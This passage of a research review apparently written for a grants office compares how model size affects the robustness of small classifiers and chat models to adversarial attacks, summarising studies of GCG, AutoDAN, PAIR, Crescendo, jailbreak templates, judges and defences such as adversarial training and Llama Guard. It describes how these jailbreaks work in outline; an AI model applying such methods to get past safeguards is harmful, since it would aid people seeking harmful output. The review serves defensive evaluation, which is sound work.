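Abdaoui and colleagues measured how much of mBERT's embedding table a single language needs. For each of 15 languages, they kept only the tokens that appeared in at least 0.05% of its Wikipedia paragraphs. For Swahili, that left 16,619 tokens, or about 14% of the vocabulary. Those tokens account for 12.8 million parameters, and adding the model's body brings the total to about 98 million. A larger Goldfish model for Swahili has 123 million parameters and a vocabulary chosen entirely for that language. By this count,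 the Goldfish model is the bigger of the two for anyone who writes only in Swahili.

They then used the tokens they had kept to build single-language versions of mBERT, with 90 to 108 million parameters each. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with training examples translated into each language, these models averaged 72.6% accuracy, against 72.8% for the full model. Accuracy fell more in Swahili, from 66.8% to 64.3%. DistilmBERT, a compressed version of mBERT with six layers instead of twelve, has 135 million parameters and averaged only 69.2%. Removing 70 million or more parameters from the embedding table lowered accuracy much less than removing 43 million by cutting layers, though DistilmBERT was also trained differently.

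Vocabulary can still matter a great deal when developers build the model. Conneau and colleagues trained three models with the same body on 100 languages, and accuracy on the same kind of test rose by more than 3 points when they increased the vocabulary from 128,000 to 512,000 items. In another experiment, they kept the total number of parameters fixed, so a larger vocabulary meant a narrower body. Increasing the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 items still raised accuracy by 2.8 points. Imani and colleagues, however, found no relationship between how much the new vocabulary changed a language's tokens and how much results in that language changed. All these tests used clean text, so they don't show whether a larger vocabulary makes a model harder to fool.

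The split also affects how much compute an attack needs. Looking up a vector takes almost no arithmetic, so for a classifier the N in 2ND should count mainly the body. Abdaoui and colleagues measured 0.24 seconds per text for both the full mBERT and its single-language versions, and 0.12 seconds for DistilmBERT. An attack step against XLM-R base therefore takes roughly as much compute as one against a larger Goldfish model on a text with the same number of tokens, even though their total parameter counts differ.

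Two models can have the same total number of parameters but bodies of very different sizes. *Machine-Created Universal Language for Cross-lingual Transfer* (2023) describes a model with as many parameters as XLM-R base but a much smaller vocabulary, which allows 17 layers with a width of 1,024. By the formula, its body has about 214 million parameters, two and a half times as many as XLM-R base's body.

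In very small models, the effect is large enough to distort comparisons within a single family. When Howe and colleagues turned the smallest Pythia model into a classifier, removing its final layer cut it from 14 million parameters to 7.6 million. That layer, like the embedding table, has one vector per vocabulary item, so the table should also have about 6.4 million parameters, leaving only about 1.2 million for the body. Their largest classifier has 11.6 billion parameters, nearly all in the body, so it is about 1,500 times as large as the smallest by total parameters but over 9,000 times as large by body parameters.

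### What else changes along with size

Pretraining text is probably the factor most likely to be mistaken for an effect of size. Conneau and colleagues trained Swahili models with the same body and vocabulary size, one on Wikipedia and one on web text. The Wikipedia model scored 60.1% on the sentence test and the web-text model scored 70.8%, a gain of almost 11 points with no extra parameters. A comparison between mBERT and XLM-R includes a difference of this kind, because mBERT was trained on Wikipedia and XLM-R on web text. The smaller and larger Goldfish models in Lent's study have the same problem, since parameters increase from 39 to 125 million while the training text increases from 10 MB to 100 MB.

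Chang and colleagues, however, trained models that come close to separating the two. For each of the 267 languages with less than 1 GB of text, they trained an additional model with 125 million parameters on all the text they had in that language. Where a language had barely more than 5 or 10 MB, this model and the 39-million-parameter model were trained on nearly the same amount of text, with the same batch size and learning rate. Lent did not include these additional models, but anyone can download and attack them.

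Architecture is a second factor. Lent describes all the models in the study as encoders, but Goldfish models are decoders, like the text generator GPT-2. A decoder computes each token's vector without using the text after it, so a changed word near the end of a message affects fewer vectors than it would in an encoder. This difference, which is unrelated to size, may make the model easier or harder to fool.

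Tokenisation, the way a model splits text into tokens, varies with the vocabulary and affects the attack when the budget is a number of tokens. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 250,000 allow many more combinations than ten from a vocabulary of 50,000, and they may add up to a longer string. A budget that counts changed words or characters avoids this.

Safety training matters mainly for chat models. Howe and colleagues used models without safety training for their classification tasks, but for harmful requests they used the Instruct versions of Qwen2.5, which are safety-trained. If size helps with harmful requests but not with spam, the difference could come from the task or the training. Testing chat models of different sizes also raises the problem of capability deficit.

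For each factor, the following table gives a pair of models that would come closest to isolating it.

| Factor | Models to compare | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Body size in a shared model | XLM-R base and XLM-R large | Length of the embedding vectors |
| Body size in a dedicated model | The two Goldfish sizes, for a language with barely more than 5 or 10 MB of text | A little text |
| Amount of pretraining text | Goldfish with 100 MB and with 1 GB | Batch size |
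| Source of pretraining text | A model trained on Wikipedia and its twin trained on web text | Amount of text |
| Architecture | The matched encoders and decoders of *Seq vs Seq* | The way each design learns from text |
| Unused vocabulary | mBERT and its single-language versions | Splitting of rare words |
| Larger vocabulary | XLM-R base and XLM-V | How the vocabulary is divided among languages |
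| Number of languages | A one-language and a seven-language model with the same body | Vocabulary, total amount of text |
| Safety training | Qwen2.5 before and after its Instruct training | Everything else taught in that training |

XLM-V has a vocabulary of a million tokens and, according to *SurreyAI 2023 Submission for the Quality Estimation Shared Task* (2023), was trained on the same 2.5 terabytes of web text as XLM-R. Comparing the two isolates the effect of vocabulary size only if the models are also the same size apart from their embeddings. Conneau and colleagues trained models suitable for comparing numbers of languages, with vocabularies of 40,000 tokens for one language and 150,000 for seven, but tested them only on clean text. Pythia is the best choice for comparing many model sizes, since all its models were trained on the same text.

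Comparing Lent's dedicated models with the shared ones doesn't isolate model size. The larger Goldfish models and XLM-R base have bodies of the same size but differ in number of languages, pretraining text, architecture and vocabulary. If XLM-R base is harder to fool, a bigger body can't be the reason. Among the shared models in the main comparison, only XLM-R large has a bigger body than the larger Goldfish models, so comparing XLM-R base with XLM-R large gives the study's best evidence on whether size alone helps.

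## Judging text classifiers of different sizes

Howe and colleagues turned the Pythia models, which differ little except in size, into classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one on 20,000 labelled examples per task. The table lists the six tasks, all in English, with the clean accuracy of the smallest and largest models in their worst runs.

| Task | What the classifier decides | Smallest model | Largest model |
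|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Film reviews | Whether a review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Helpfulness | Which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmlessness | Which of two chatbot conversations is less harmful | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| Passwords | Whether two passwords match | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Word length | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% |

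On the spam and password tasks, even the smallest model is nearly perfect before an attack, so a gap between larger and smaller models under attack has little to do with their accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Size without adversarial training

Larger models resisted the GCG attack better on average, but the benefit varied widely by task. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. Size made no difference on the word-length task, and on spam, GCG succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Larger models also tended to do better against two attacks that don't need a copy of the model, but the trend was weaker.

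Some of this unevenness is due to chance. The tests used only one pretraining run of each size, so they could not directly show how much a second run would differ. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same project, instead compared copies of each model from different points in the last 3% of pretraining. Even these near-identical copies could differ a lot in robustness after fine-tuning. Such random factors could outweigh the effect of doubling model size, and sometimes even that of a tenfold increase.

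This weakens the best evidence on size in Lent's study, the comparison between XLM-R base and XLM-R large. The larger model's body is only 3.6 times as big, and averaging over many languages does not remove the random variation from a single pretraining run, so a gap between the two models in either direction could be due to chance.

The 2024 tests also covered the model sizes that matter most for small languages. On spam, Howe and colleagues found that models above 100 million parameters did markedly better than smaller ones, and that robustness then stayed roughly level up to about 1 billion. The 39-million-parameter Goldfish models are below that threshold, while the 125-million-parameter ones and XLM-R large are both in the level range. But this result comes from one task in one language, and the threshold may be different for models that divide their parameters differently between body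 and embedding table.

The attacker's effort had a much more regular effect than model size. Howe and colleagues found that the odds of success (successes divided by failures) grow roughly as a power of the compute spent on the attack:

ρ / (1 − ρ) = c × κ^a,

where ρ is the attack success rate, κ is the compute, and c and a are constants fitted to each model. Suppose a is 0.5 for a small model and the attack succeeds 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. Four times the compute doubles the odds to 2 to 9, a success rate of 18%. If a is 0.25 for a larger model, the same increase in compute takes the rate from 10% to only about 14%.

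In most tests, *a* was smaller for larger models, so attackers gained less from extra compute. But under GCG, size hardly affected *a* on the password and word-length tasks, and under one of the other attacks, *a* was higher for larger models on the spam task.

Larger Qwen2.5 models were more robust on the harmlessness task but not on spam. Howe and colleagues suspect that the small Qwen models get some of their robustness from training text written by larger models, which may be enough for an easy task like spam, but they did not test this. If they are right, a team could make a small model more robust without enlarging it, provided some larger model writes well in the target language.

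The trend was most consistent in the one task that used chat models. Howe and colleagues put harmful questions to the Instruct versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and had another chat model, GPT-4o, judge whether the replies answered them. Before any attack, the smallest model refused 56% of the questions and the largest refused 98%. On the questions that each model had refused, GCG succeeded less often against larger models. The larger models' advantage is probably greater than this suggests, because the smallest model's test left out the many questions it had failed to refuse even without an attack.

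Howe and colleagues attribute the trend to safety training, because their classifiers showed a similar pattern after several rounds of adversarial training. The benefit of size also depends on the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. Reaching a 50% attack success rate took 20 times as much compute on the larger model with GCG, but only 2.8 times as much with stock prompt templates.

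### Reworded texts and edited replies

People who want to get a false claim past the grants office are more likely to reword it than to add a string of odd tokens. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) attacked classifiers with TextFooler and a second method that swaps synonyms. They had fine-tuned the classifiers on 600 examples, about as many as a small office could label, to recognise hate speech, political bias or gender bias. In a second set-up, they first trained the models on 12,000 examples of a related task. The table shows the attack success rates, averaged over the three tasks.

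| Model | Parameters | Fine-tuned directly | With extra training on a related task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 46.5% | 53.0% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 41.5% | 49.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 40.6% | 44.7% |
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 43.9% | 48.8% |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 40.5% | 45.3% |
| GPT-2 large | 762 million | 44.2% | 44.8% |

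Turbal and colleagues write that with direct fine-tuning, attack success fell with size in BERT and RoBERTa and rose in GPT-2, but their detailed results, averaged here, do not show this. BERT-large was slightly easier to fool than BERT, RoBERTa hardly changed with size, and the mid-sized GPT-2 model was the hardest of the GPT-2 models to fool. Roughly tripling the size of BERT or RoBERTa changed the attack success rate by less than three percentage points.

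The extra training made all seven models easier to fool on average, but the largest model in each family lost the least robustness. An office that trains a small model on a related dataset because it has few labels should therefore then retest that model under attack.

Turbal and colleagues also tested three models with 1.5 to 2.7 billion parameters. With direct fine-tuning, these were the easiest of all to fool, at roughly 50% to 56%. Size may not be the cause, however, because the team fine-tuned these models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

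Robustness also didn't improve steadily with size in a test of *reward models*, which score chatbot replies and help developers train chat models. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) compared three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a series trained on 26 million comparisons between replies. Each of 100 prompts came with one good reply and three bad ones. The attacker edited a bad reply until it outscored the good one or the attack reached 512 steps. All the models faced the same prompts, and each had ranked the good reply first before the attack.

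| Attack | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random typing errors and word shuffles | 86.0% | 57.3% | 84.0% |
| Token swaps chosen with a copy of the model | 86.3% | 68.3% | 88.0% |
| Plausible word swaps suggested by another model | 95.0% | 89.7% | 93.7% |
| Unrelated sentence added to the good reply | 0.46% | 0.56% | 2.01% |

The last row shows how often the added sentence raised the good reply's score, which it should never do. The middle model was the hardest to fool with all three kinds of edits, and the largest did about as badly as the smallest. Three models are too few to rule out a general benefit from size, and the developers built the largest on an earlier version of Llama than the other two. But the results show that replacing a 3-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one can make a system less robust.

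### Adversarial training, round by round

Howe and colleagues then gave their classifiers adversarial training, mainly with GCG. Each round has three steps:

1. Attack 200 training examples, using the model in its current state, and add the results to a growing pool with their correct labels.
2. Choose 1,000 examples to train on. In the first round, 200 are attacked and 800 are clean. From the fourth round on, 800 come from the pool, with a preference for recent examples and those on which the model does worst.
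3. Train the model on these examples, save a copy and start again.

The clean examples keep the model from getting worse at its original task. The attack gets stronger over time, from 8 steps per text to 64, because a weak attack soon stops finding mistakes.

On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Further rounds reduced it to below 5% for models of every size. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved.

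A low success rate can mean that the test attack was too weak. Tamber and colleagues trained a search model to resist random typing errors, which cut the success rate of a modest attack from 72% to 9%. When they ran the attack for longer and with more variants, it succeeded 78% of the time. Howe and colleagues also tried a stronger attack, with 128 steps instead of 64, and found that much of the protection held at every model size.

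Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still used more compute overall, because compute per pass grows with parameter count. A model ten times as large would have to finish in about a tenth of the rounds to use the same compute as the smaller one, but the actual reduction in rounds was smaller than that.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the Pythia data to measure this. The compute needed to bring the attack success rate below 10% grew in proportion to

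N^0.60,

where N is the parameter count, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times the compute (10^0.60 ≈ 4). If each round costs ten times as much, that means about 40% as many rounds. The larger model has the advantage when people have to write the attacked examples by hand, since examples are then the main expense. When a program generates them, the smaller model is cheaper to train.

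The training schedule may exaggerate how quickly the larger models learned. To keep total compute similar, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds and the largest only 5. In both cases the attack grew from 8 to 64 steps over the whole run, so by the third round the largest model was training on attacks of about 42 steps and the smallest on attacks of about 11. But the schedule can't explain the whole difference. In the 2024 tests, they used the same ten-step attack for every size up to 1 billion parameters, and larger models still learned faster.

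### Attacks that differ from the training

The office can't know in advance which attack it will face. The training put the added string at the end of the text, so Howe and colleagues tested other positions. When they inserted it 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their resistance, while smaller ones improved more slowly with further training or stopped improving. When they put it at the start, no model resisted reliably, though they ran this resource-intensive test only once per model.

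One possible explanation is that the models learned something like "ignore odd tokens near the end", and larger models learned a looser version of the rule. Training on strings in several positions would protect the model only against strings in the positions the developer had thought of.

Resistance to GCG also transferred to a weaker attack that builds its string one token at a time, and model size did not affect how well it transferred. The results were less consistent when models were trained on random strings and tested on GCG. In 2024, Howe and colleagues saw clear protection only in the larger models. In later, fuller experiments, they found that small models gained more, with attack success falling from above 95% to below 75%. They suspect that larger models already had subtler defences that random strings could add little to. The finding reversed between two versions of the same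 project, which is a good reason not to rely on either result.

### When attacker and defender both spend more

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute that the defender spends on adversarial training against the compute that an attacker then needs, per text, to succeed 2% of the time. Both axes are logarithmic, and each model size has its own line. If a line has slope s, then

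attack compute needed ∝ (defence compute)^s.

A slope of 1 would mean that when the defender doubles their compute, the attacker must double theirs to keep the same success rate. The slope was below 1 for every model size. With a slope of 0.5, for example, when the defender doubles their compute, the attacker needs only 2^0.5 ≈ 1.4 times as much to keep succeeding 2% of the time. If the attacker also doubles their compute, their success rate rises. After ten doublings, the defender uses 1,024 times as much compute as at the start, while the attacker needs only 32 times as much. The slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

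Howe and colleagues nevertheless think defenders could eventually gain the advantage. The lines for larger models lie higher and further to the left, which means that attackers need more compute to match the same amount of defence compute. If this continues as models grow, the lines will eventually cross the diagonal where both sides use equal compute, and attacking will take more compute than defending.

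Adam Gleave, who worked on the study, had been less hopeful about the earlier results. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024) said that defending a model took orders of magnitude more compute than attacking it, and that this balance barely changed with model size. Larger models were harder to exploit, but attackers also had more to gain from exploiting them.

Part of the shift in the lines follows from model size alone. Suppose two models need the same number of training rounds and the same number of attack steps, but one is ten times as large. Attacker and defender then each use ten times as much compute on the larger model. With a slope of 0.5, its line lies about three times higher at any given level of defence compute (10^0.5 ≈ 3.2). Yet after the same number of rounds, the ratio of attack compute to defence compute is the same for both models. Larger models shift that ratio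 in the defender's favour only if they also need fewer rounds of training or more steps to fool.

Canale's exponent implies that larger models need fewer rounds, but Howe and colleagues report that large and small models benefit about equally from adversarial training, and that large ones keep any initial advantage without increasing it. This finding is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the training becomes increasingly effective as models grow.

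A trend among small models may also not hold for larger ones. Canale proves that if the compute needed for defence is a sum of several power laws, a fit to small models underestimates how fast it grows in large ones. Suppose this compute is 100 × n^0.6 + n^1.2, where n is the model's size relative to the smallest one tested. Over the first thousandfold increase in size, roughly the range Pythia covers, it grows with an average exponent of about 0.67. Between n = 10,000 and n = 100,000, the exponent is about 1.1, and defence compute grows as a share of pretraining compute. Nobody knows whether the compute really needed has a second term like this, and tests on models of Pythia's size could easily miss it.

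Equal spending by attacker and defender is not a natural break-even point, because the defender pays for training once while the attacker pays for every text. A defence that costs a million times as much as one attack could still be worthwhile for a model that faces millions of attacks. But a 2% success rate still lets one message in 50 through, which may be all that someone submitting false claims needs.

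Even if the hopeful extrapolation is correct, the crossover would require a model larger than any tested. The largest had nearly 12 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as a dedicated model like the larger Goldfish. The more useful finding for the grants office is that a few rounds of adversarial training made small classifiers much more robust, at least against the kind of attack used in the training.

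## Judging chat models of different sizes

Chat models of different sizes are harder to compare than classifiers. Another language model usually has to classify each response, which may be a refusal, a full answer, a vague answer or gibberish, as a success or failure for the attacker. Developers also train their models to refuse in different ways, which can easily matter more than size.

### Deciding what counts as a success

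Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, built a set of harmful requests and an automatic judge that later studies have reused. They count an attack as successful if the model clearly tries to do what the request asks, even if it does so badly, for example by writing a malicious program full of errors. They chose this rule to separate a model's willingness from its ability. For requests to reproduce copyrighted text, however, their judge checks whether the text itself appears in the reply. On these requests, attacks succeeded more often against the largest models, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the smaller ones could not recite the text.

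Judges also make mistakes. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, considers a judge that recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 1% of all other replies. If attacks really succeed at a rate t, this judge reports

0.90 × t + 0.01 × (1 − t).

A model that complies 1% of the time gets a reported rate of 1.9%, and about half of that consists of the judge's errors.

A judge's mistakes distort a comparison of sizes more when they are more frequent for some models than for others. In Pal's tests, one person rechecked a tenth of the judge's decisions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the person and the judge scored 0.91 for a model with 72 billion parameters but only 0.71 for one with 0.5 billion. Nearly a third of the small model's replies under attack were neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer, which makes them hard for anyone to score.

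### Early tests of size

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 people in the United States to talk a chat assistant into saying harmful things. They collected 38,961 attempts against models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Some of the models had no protection, and others had one of three kinds:

- example conversations, placed in front of the user's text, that show good behaviour
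- a filter that generates 16 replies and shows only the least harmful ones
- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which here meant training the model to earn high marks from a program that scores replies for harmlessness

Larger models were harder to attack only among the RLHF models, and only according to the automatic harmlessness score. The attackers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size. The automatic score is weak evidence here, because the RLHF models were trained with the same kind of scoring program, and larger models were trained with larger ones. The human ratings are not much more reliable. When reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement on a five-point scale was only 0.32, and it rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. Choosing the least harmful of 16 replies gave the strongest protection overall,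 even in the smallest model, but the replies tended to be evasive.

Two years later, Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. They reported "no correlation between robustness and model size within model families", based on six families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Robustness differed greatly between families, so they concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size. Even their smallest models are many times larger than any dedicated model that a language with a gigabyte of text is likely to support.

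### Fifty-nine small models

In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested the sizes that matter more to the grants office. They took 59 chat models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, and asked each model 70 harmful questions in English. They asked every question in 12 ways, from a plain request to elaborate attacks, and scored the replies with the judge from Mazeika and colleagues. Their attack success rates cover all 70 questions, including those a model would have answered without any attack.

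For 61% of the models, the average success rate across the 12 methods was above 40%. More than a third of the models answered over half of the questions when asked plainly. Questions about fraud, which the grants office would worry about most, had an average success rate of 50%. There were only five of them, so the true figure could plausibly be from 36% to 64%.

To look for an effect of size, Wang and colleagues calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 (the larger the model, the lower the success rate) to +1 (the larger, the higher). Between size and the average success rate the correlation was +0.11. Its p-value, adjusted because they ran 65 such tests, was 0.51, so chance could easily produce a correlation this weak. The average hides opposite trends, though. Success rose with size for three attacks that a model has to follow in order to fall for:

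- AutoDAN, which evolves long templates written by people (+0.44)
- SimpleAdaptive, which combines an elaborate template with a string found by search (+0.50)
- Crescendo, which starts a harmless conversation and steers it step by step towards the harmful request (+0.41)

AutoDAN never succeeded against SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters. It succeeded 34% of the time against the version with 360 million and 61% of the time against the version with 1.7 billion.

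Models trained on more text were better at refusing plain requests (correlation −0.49), but no better at resisting SimpleAdaptive or Crescendo. The correlation may partly reflect who made the models, since developers who can afford trillions of training tokens can probably also afford more safety training. Either way, the result is discouraging for small languages, which have far less text to train on. Even Dolly, the model with the least training text here, was trained on 300 billion tokens, about 1,500 times as much text as the largest Goldfish collections.

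The correlations are weak evidence of what would happen if one developer made the same model larger, because they mix model families with very different training. Seven versions of the TinyLlama chat model, all with 1.1 billion parameters, had average success rates from 26% to 59%. The 59 models are also far from independent, so the p-values understate the uncertainty.

Comparisons within a family are more relevant to the office's question. Wang and colleagues added two larger models as a baseline, including StableLM 2 with 12 billion parameters. Asked plainly, this model answered 13 of the 70 questions, while the version with 1.6 billion parameters answered 53. With 70 questions, the margin of error is at most about 12 percentage points either way, so the gap of 57 points is not due to chance. The table compares the two models under other attacks, alongside the two smallest models from Google's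 Gemma family.

| Method | StableLM 2, 1.6 billion | StableLM 2, 12 billion | Gemma 3, 270 million | Gemma 3, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 75.7% | 18.6% | 12.9% | 22.9% |
| Evolved template (AutoDAN) | 65.7% | 85.7% | 0% | 87.1% |
| Template plus string (SimpleAdaptive) | 80.0% | 94.3% | 0% | 92.9% |
| String of odd tokens (UAT) | 74.3% | 34.3% | 35.7% | 24.3% |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 84.3% | 75.7% | 35.7% | 45.7% |
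| Conversation (Crescendo) | 45.7% | 40.0% | 31.4% | 44.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 68.0% | 51.4% | 20.1% | 38.8% |

The larger StableLM model is much safer than the smaller one against plain harmful requests, but more vulnerable to AutoDAN and SimpleAdaptive. These attacks adapt a template or an added string to the model under attack. Templates copied unchanged worked slightly less often on the larger model than on the smaller one (53% against 59%). An office that tested only plain requests would miss the larger model's weakness to adaptive attacks.

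Training affected how often models of the same size answered. A version of MiniCPM with about 2 billion parameters, trained only on example replies, answered 19% of the plain requests. Another version answered 46% after also going through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the replies that people prefer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the preferences rewarded helpfulness and included too few cases where refusing was the better reply.

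They found an even larger effect in small models that had learned by imitating a bigger one. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, an ordinary model of this kind with 1.5 billion parameters, had an average success rate of 29%. The rates were 6.7% and 1.6% for two others of the same size whose training examples included reasoning about safety. Small size evidently doesn't prevent a chat model from refusing harmful requests, even under attack. Whether such a model is useful to an office also depends on how many harmless questions it refuses (over-refusal).

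### Attacks that fail because the model cannot follow them

The Gemma model with 270 million parameters has the lowest average attack success rate of all 59 models, but its results fit a lack of capability much better than they fit resistance to attacks. The two attacks that never worked on it both depend on the model following a long set of instructions, and they succeed about 90% of the time on the Gemma model with 1 billion parameters. Strings of odd tokens, which require no understanding, worked better on the smaller model than on the larger one.

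MobiLlama with 0.5 billion parameters is an even clearer case. It answered 53% of the plain harmful requests, so a tendency to refuse does not explain why Crescendo succeeded only 1.4% of the time. To check whether models were failing to follow the attacks, Wang and colleagues had another model rate how relevant each reply was to the harmful request. The families that seemed to resist complex attacks had lost track of what the attacker wanted. Their replies were the least relevant, and their relevance dropped most between plain requests and attacks.

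A deficit also limits the damage when an attack works. In the harmful replies of many weaker models, more than 40% of three-word sequences were repeats, compared with less than 5% for the two larger baseline models. TinyLlama repeated generic phrases without any practical detail. The judge counts such a reply as a successful attack because the model tried to comply. However, a fake notice from the grants office could do harm even if it were badly written, so the office can't rely on this limit.

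The same effect appears in languages that a model has barely learned. Wang and colleagues translated their questions into six languages and asked them directly. The 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM 2, officially an English-only model, answered 76% of the questions in English, 46% in Chinese and none in Swahili. Wang and colleagues attribute the low rates in Swahili and Bengali mainly to models being unable to write coherent text in these languages. The judge is built on Llama 2, a mainly English model, so it may also have missed some harmful replies.

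The office cannot interpret a low attack success rate in its own language until somebody has checked that the model can hold an ordinary conversation in that language. A chat model built to write the language well would lose the accidental protection that comes from writing it badly. It would be closer to StableLM in English than to StableLM in Swahili. The simplest check is to ask the model harmless questions of similar length and difficulty, and to sort its replies to harmful questions into refusals, answers and nonsense.

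### From small models to large ones

Pal compared sizes over a much wider range, from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each of 12 models received 400 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside published templates from earlier attacks. The table shows the two families with three sizes each. Its last column subtracts all confused replies (neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer), on the worst-case assumption that the judge had wrongly counted every one as a success.

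| Model | Parameters | Plain requests | With template | With template, less confused replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% | 15.3% |

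The fall with size is steep and agrees with what Howe and colleagues saw when they attacked Qwen2.5 chat models with GCG. In the last column, however, size brings almost no benefit between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, which fits the flat average that Wang and colleagues found below 5 billion. Nearly all of the remaining benefit comes from the step to 70 billion parameters or more.

At that same step, Pal also switched from running compressed models on a single graphics processor to using hosted ones, so more than size changed. The Llama models also belong to two different generations. Compression probably didn't make the small models weak, since Wang and colleagues found that several ways of compressing Qwen2.5 made it slightly more robust. Pal did not run any model both ways, which would have shown whether the switch affected the results.

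Templates multiplied the odds of a successful attack by about 6 to 18 for every model but hardly changed their ranking. A test with plain requests is therefore a fair guide to which model is safer against attackers who reuse published templates, but it badly understates how often each model will fail. StableLM's results show that the ranking is also unreliable when attackers adapt a template to the model.

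Rates from different studies are even less comparable. Wang and colleagues also tried human-written templates, which succeeded 7% of the time against the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Pal's figure for the same model is 66%. The two studies used different templates, judges and settings for generating replies.

Other recent results point in several directions:

- *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared closely matched models. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average vulnerability fell from 0.78 at 150 million parameters to 0.70 at 300 million and 0.49 at 1 billion.
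- *JailBound* (2026) found that the middle sizes were the weakest. In the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma series, the models with 14, 9 and 12 billion parameters were easier to attack than both smaller and larger ones.
- *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between size and success across seven models, which is too few to rule out chance. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters had a success rate of 62%, twice that of a Llama model with 3 billion.

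The first of these deserves the most weight, because its models differ least apart from size and are of sizes that a small language might be able to support. It suggests that developers can expect a small model to become harder to attack if they enlarge it without changing the training. Buyers choosing among finished models can't count on this, because differences in training often have a larger effect than size.

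Commercial providers often sell a smaller and a larger version of the same model, which would make a natural comparison if they published the sizes. Pal tested one such pair from an older generation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google has not disclosed their parameter counts. Attacks using templates succeeded 13.4% of the time on Flash and 9.4% on Pro. With 400 requests each, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.4 percentage points, so the 4-point gap could be chance. An office choosing between two versions like these should test both, because knowing which is larger helps little.

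### The attacker's model

Many attackers now use a language model to write a request, read the reply and try again. PAIR, which works this way, was the most effective method in the tests by Wang and colleagues. The model they used to write PAIR's requests had 13 billion parameters, more than any of the 59 targets.

*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) studied more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models. More capable models were better attackers and, apart from a few early Llama models, also harder targets. Attack success depended on the capability gap between attacker and target, and dropped sharply once the target was more capable.

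Nathanson, Williams and Matuszek (2025), in *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment*, looked at size instead of capability. They ran over 6,000 conversations between attackers and targets with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters, and three other models scored the harm in each. Average harm rose with the logarithm of the size ratio, with a correlation of 0.51, so the ratio accounts for about a quarter of the variation (0.51² ≈ 0.26). But the ratio combines two effects, because

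log(attacker size / target size) = log(attacker size) − log(target size).

A correlation with the left-hand side could come almost entirely from the attackers. Harm varied more between attackers than between targets, which is some evidence for this. Attackers that often refused to take part also caused much less harm. Nathanson and colleagues therefore give good evidence that a large attacker is dangerous to a small target, but weaker evidence that enlarging the target would help.

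This kind of gap is bad for small dedicated models. Anyone can rent an attacking model far more capable than one with a few hundred million parameters, and tripling the smaller model's size would barely narrow the gap. Test results also go out of date, because the models available to attackers keep improving while the office's assistant stays the same until somebody retrains it.

### Five defences for small chat models

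Wang and colleagues then tested all 59 models with four defences that leave the model unchanged, and three of the models with a fifth that retrains it.

| Defence | How it works | Effect on attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Blocks text containing a stretch that a small language model finds very surprising | Close to zero for GCG; almost no change for PAIR |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | A second model screens each request | Roughly halved for most attacks; down only 2% for SimpleAdaptive |
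| Retokenisation | Splits the request into unusual tokens to break up the attack | Down to about 20% for most attacks |
| Self-reminder | Adds instructions to answer responsibly | Down by 16% at most |
| R2D2 | Adversarial training | Average down from 58% to 10% on three models |

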